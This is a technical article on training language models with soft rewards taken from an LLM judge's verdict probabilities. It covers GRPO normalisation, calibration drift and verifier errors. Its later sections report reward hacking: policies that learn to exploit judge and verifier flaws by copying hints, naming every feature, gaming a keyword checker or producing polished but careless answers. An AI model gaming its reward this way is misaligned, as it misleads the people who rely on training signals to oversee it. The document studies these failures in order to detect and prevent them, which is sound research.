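For a verdict-token judge, the size of the noise depends on its source. Rounding one logit by 0.125, the bfloat16 step described earlier, moves a score of 0.98 by about 0.002. Rewording the prompt could move it more. If the new wording changed each answer's log-odds margin by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores near 0.98 would move by about 0.01, as much as the gaps in the example.

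Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the four answers advantages of −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01. The group would then influence training much less than one whose scores range from 0.2 to 0.9. Omitting the division also restores the equality between sampled and soft rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that when models were trained to predict random outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation pushed them towards overconfident predictions, while updates without that division were approximately unbiased.

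*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a reward that combines a judge's score with the outcome of running a plan. It proves that if the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, only the outcome determines how the answers rank.

### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

Training can use the score as $p$, $\log p$ or the log-odds margin. All three rank answers in the same order but space them differently. A small increase in $p$ raises $\log p$ by $1/p$ times as much, and the margin by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. The logarithm therefore stretches differences most between low scores, while the margin stretches them most near 0 and 1.

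The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group with widely spread scores.

| Score | Reward $p$ | Reward $\log p$ | Reward log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.04 | −1.54 | −1.37 |
| 0.10 | −0.78 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| 0.50 | +0.35 | +0.71 | +0.46 |
| 0.90 | +1.48 | +1.04 | +1.33 |

Training concentrates on the best answer when the reward is $p$, whereas $\log p$ makes it concentrate on avoiding the worst one and treat the answers at 0.50 and 0.90 more alike. For the group between 0.97 and 0.99, the two rewards give practically the same advantages because the logarithm is almost linear over such a short range.

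The logarithm also has no lower limit, so one extremely low score can dominate a group. Suppose the scores are 0.000001, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With $\log p$, the last three have advantages of +0.52, +0.58 and +0.63, and training hardly distinguishes between them. With $p$, their advantages are −0.07, +0.52 and +1.12.

Even without group normalisation, choosing $p$ or $\log p$ as the reward can change which policy is best, because the logarithm favours consistent scores. A policy whose answers always score 0.5 has a lower average $p$ than one whose answers score 0.9 or 0.2 equally often, but it has a higher average $\log p$ (−0.69 against −0.86).

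*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compared these rewards in training, with Qwen2.5 1.5B as the policy and DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. The judge had to say whether it had written the answer itself, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is the normalised probability of "1", which the program clips to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before taking the logarithm. This reward doesn't measure correctness directly, but the judge was much better than the policy at the tasks, so answers that resembled its own were more likely to be right.

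A pilot experiment used grade-school math problems from GSM8K and Python programming problems from KodCode for training. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on about 300 validation problems for each dataset.

| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Log-odds margin | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| $p$ | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| 1 if $p$ is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

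In the pilot, $\log p$ had the largest gain on both tasks, but each figure comes from one training run. The mean gains have standard errors of 1.8 to 2.0 points, which account for the choice of validation problems but not for variation between runs. The main experiments repeated each setting three times, and the standard deviation between runs reached 4 points for the same kind of reward. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that $\log p$ is the best of the four rewards and hardly any evidence about the order of the other three.

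The main experiments also include a reward closer to ordinary judging. The same judge assessed whether the answer fully solved the task, and the reward was the logarithm of its normalised probability for "1". The table gives the average accuracy over three runs. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and Spider tests database queries.

| Task | Before training | "Did you write this?" | "Is this correct?" | Automatic check against the right answer |
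|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| KodCode | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Spider | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 59.0% |

A judge's log-probability did about as well as automatic checking on most tasks, although the judge never saw the right answers. This may be partly because it gives a signal more often. With the authorship reward, at most 1.1% of groups had four equal rewards, compared with 74% to 93% for the automatic check. The reward was also somewhat informative when every answer was wrong. For pairs of failed KodCode programs that passed different numbers of tests, the program that passed more had the higher reward 61.8% of the time.

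The low average on Spider comes from one run that ended at 0%, while the other two reached 61.5% and 60.3%. In the failed run, the policy began adding explanations around its queries, which the test program does not accept. The judge scored 270 of 391 such answers above 0.5, so its reward did little to prevent them.

The same study also used GPT-5 Mini as a judge without token probabilities. The reward was $\log\frac{m+1}{12}$, where $m$ is the number of favourable verdicts out of ten and the added constants prevent the logarithm of zero. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.9 on KodCode and 15.6 on Spider in single runs. On GSM8K it fell by 22.7 points because the policy came to use a mathematical notation that the test program rejects.

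### Soft against hard rewards in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*

The most detailed comparison of soft and hard rewards comes from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Its judge compares the last step of an answer with a reference answer written by an expert, which is usually easier than judging without a reference. If $c$ is the sampled verdict, the soft reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P(1) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1 - P(0) & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

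If the judge puts all its probability on "1" and "0", $P(1)$ equals $1 - P(0)$, so the reward is the verdict score whichever label the judge prints. Any probability on other tokens counts as unfavourable when the judge prints 1 and as favourable when it prints 0. For example, if the judge gives 0.30 to "1", 0.50 to "0" and 0.20 to other tokens, the answer earns 0.30 when the sampled verdict is favourable and 0.50 when it is unfavourable. Dividing $P(1)$ by $P(1) + P(0)$ would avoid this reversal and give 0.375 in both cases. The problem should be small for a judge that almost always prints one of the two labels.

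Each policy started as Qwen2.5 7B and trained on 30,000 questions, either from school mathematics or from college exams in at least 48 subjects. One judge was Qwen2.5 72B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts. The table shows test accuracy for REINFORCE and two variants, RLOO and REINFORCE++. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on the college exams.

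| Judge and algorithm | Mathematics, hard | Mathematics, soft | Multi-subject, hard | Multi-subject, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, REINFORCE | 62.5% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| 7B, RLOO | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| 7B, REINFORCE++ | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| 72B, REINFORCE | 62.7% | 62.3% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| 72B, RLOO | 61.6% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| 72B, REINFORCE++ | 61.6% | 61.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% |

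On mathematics, the type of reward made little difference. On the multi-subject exams, soft rewards beat hard rewards by 1.9 to 3.9 points with REINFORCE and RLOO, but matched or trailed them with REINFORCE++. The paper suggests that the judges were nearly certain about mathematics, where matching an answer to its reference is easy, and more cautious about other subjects. This fits the variance argument, since soft rewards can differ from hard ones only when the judge is uncertain.

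The paper reports no repeated runs and no error bars. With 6,000 multi-subject test questions, the difference between two policies has a standard error of at most about 0.8 points from question sampling. This cannot easily explain a gain of 3.9 points, but variation between training runs might. In a separate experiment with RLOO, the 7-billion-parameter judge and hard rewards, a policy trained on 20,000 questions reached 30.8%, 2.7 points more than the 30,000-question policy in the table. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but this gap is larger than the advantage of soft rewards under RLOO. With 100,000 questions, the policy trained on hard rewards reached 35.0%, above every soft-reward result in the table.

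Soft rewards may also have changed the size of the updates. The paper normalises rewards over a whole batch, which scales them up more when their spread is smaller. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.1 for soft rewards and 0.49 for hard rewards. After normalisation, the same difference in score would have almost five times as much effect with soft rewards. Some of the gain might come from this higher effective learning rate.

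Qwen2.5 72B produced the training labels and also graded the test answers, so a policy that learned to exploit Qwen's mistakes would also do better on the test. The paper found high agreement between this grader and GPT-4o. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.88 on multi-subject answers.

A graded (soft) reward can do worse than a hard one. The paper also tested rule-based rewards. The hard version checks whether the reference appears in the answer, and the soft version measures how many words the two share. With REINFORCE, the soft version lowered multi-subject accuracy from 24.2% to 20.3%, probably because extra words in a correct answer reduce the overlap.

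Later comparisons also favour soft rewards, with some qualifications. In the authorship pilot, $p$ beat the hard reward by only 1.7 points, while $\log p$ beat it by 6.0. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge's probability as the GRPO reward and measured how often attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded. For Llama, the success rates after training were 0.040 and 0.153, and for Qwen the rate fell to about a fifth of its starting level. Converting the same judge's probabilities to hard rewards weakened the effect. However, all 15 saved versions of the Llama policy trained with soft rewards lost to the starting model on general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness reversed this for Llama but not for Qwen.

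### Why calibration can fail as the policy changes

Training changes the answers that the judge has to score. A judge can therefore lose its calibration even though its own weights never change.

Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to two types of answer. One type is sound and is right 97% of the time. The other is polished but careless and is right 40% of the time. If 96.5% of the answers with this score are sound and 3.5% are careless, the overall success rate is

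$$0.965 \times 0.97 + 0.035 \times 0.40 = 0.95$$

The score is perfectly calibrated before training. If training raises the careless type's share to one half, the success rate falls to 0.685, but the judge treats each type as before and its score stays at 0.95.

Careless answers can spread because the reward does not distinguish them from sound ones. On a hard question, the policy may rarely find a sound answer but can easily write a polished one, so most of the reward goes to polished answers. Even when the policy can produce both types, a slight preference by the judge can be enough to make careless answers spread. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy weights each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.01, careless answers need to score only 0.033 more than sound ones to rise from 3.5% to half of this group.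 A calibration chart with ten bins would usually put both scores in the same bin.

The base-rate correction described earlier doesn't cover this case, and a curve fitted on the old answers would leave the score at 0.95. A new curve fitted on recent answers would lower the score to 0.685, but it would do so for sound and careless answers alike.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when such errors spread. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether each answer earns a reward. Their verifier gives a hard reward and accepts every right answer, but also some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the wrong answers' share of everything the verifier accepts. Let $g_R$, $g_W$ and $g_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers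 more probable. For exact, very small training steps, $q$ grows if and only if

$$(g_W - g_R)\cdot(g_R - g_N) + q\,\lVert g_W - g_R\rVert^2 > 0$$

The inner product is positive when a change that favours right answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. The squared term is never negative and grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when accepted errors started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%.

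Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this problem from the training record. With the same verifier, the policy would get the same rewards and go through the same training whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong, so no analysis of the record can tell the two cases apart. The same reasoning applies to soft rewards, because a judge's probabilities do not depend on facts it cannot access. Checking calibration during training therefore requires new reference labels for answers from the current policy.

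Losing calibration does not necessarily harm training. In the authorship study, the average score was 0.44 below the share of right answers on CommonsenseQA, yet accuracy rose by 12.4 points. On GSM8K it was 0.37 below, and accuracy rose by 13.0 points. On KodCode the gap was at most 0.02, but accuracy rose by only 5.4 points. The comparison is rough because the judge was not estimating correctness, but the results are consistent with how GRPO works, since shifting every score in a group by the same amount does not change its updates.

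### Measured gaps between training rewards and reference scores

Most studies that track reward hacking use rewards from hard verdicts or rules rather than token probabilities. They measure how a policy adapts to a judge's mistakes. This can also happen with soft rewards, but the size of the effect may differ.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. The training judge gave a binary verdict on each rubric criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three reference models rejected.

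| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Error rates among newly credited criteria are higher than the judges' overall error rates. On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria, judged against the panel's majority vote. Newly credited criteria contain more errors because they include every verdict that flipped from unfavourable to favourable by chance. These flips also make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows, which could explain part of the rise in the error rate.

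Other evidence suggests that the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, did misdirect the policy's training. The rewards it gave kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving and ended at 0.316.

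Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied statement as explicit, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors. The stronger judge made far fewer errors, but it could not fix gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the starting model.

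Moya and colleagues produced a much larger gap in an artificial task. A small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but the right last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. The researchers then checked a quarter of the accepted answers and added an update that made the errors they found less likely, which raised correctness to 95.2%.

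*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. The policy had to name the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it, and a program compared its answer with the features that actually determined the decision. The researchers then replaced this exact reward with flawed ones and trained for 150 steps. The true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

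| Training reward | True score after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Decision is right, whatever the explanation | 0.714 | 137 |
| Exact method, but with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model identifies the named features | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy could exploit the second reward by naming every feature, which is always enough to determine the decision. It learned to name more of them, and in the first run the reward reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The binary reward for a right decision gave nearly every answer a 1, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

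With one rule missing, the reward ended 0.31 to 0.38 below the true score, but the policy did about as well as with the exact reward. The reward still ranked most explanations correctly, and the training algorithm compared answers only within groups. The language-model judge also did no measurable harm in a single run, but it extracted features from the explanation instead of giving a Yes/No verdict. In a replication with different software and models, the reward with the loophole lowered the true score by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiments.

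Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

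As long as $J$ is positive, random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But when a checker in another study accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the policy learned to use the word and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Crafted inputs can also make some language-model judges approve answers with no real content.

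For verdicts sampled from a soft score, $J$ is the mean score of right answers minus the mean score of wrong ones. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* tracked both means on Spider during training. The policy saw every question twice. Between the first and second pass, the mean score of wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, while that of right queries stayed near 0.95. $J$ therefore fell from about 0.57 to 0.47, although the judge had not changed. The policy's accuracy still improved, but part of the rise in its average reward came from higher scores on wrong queries.
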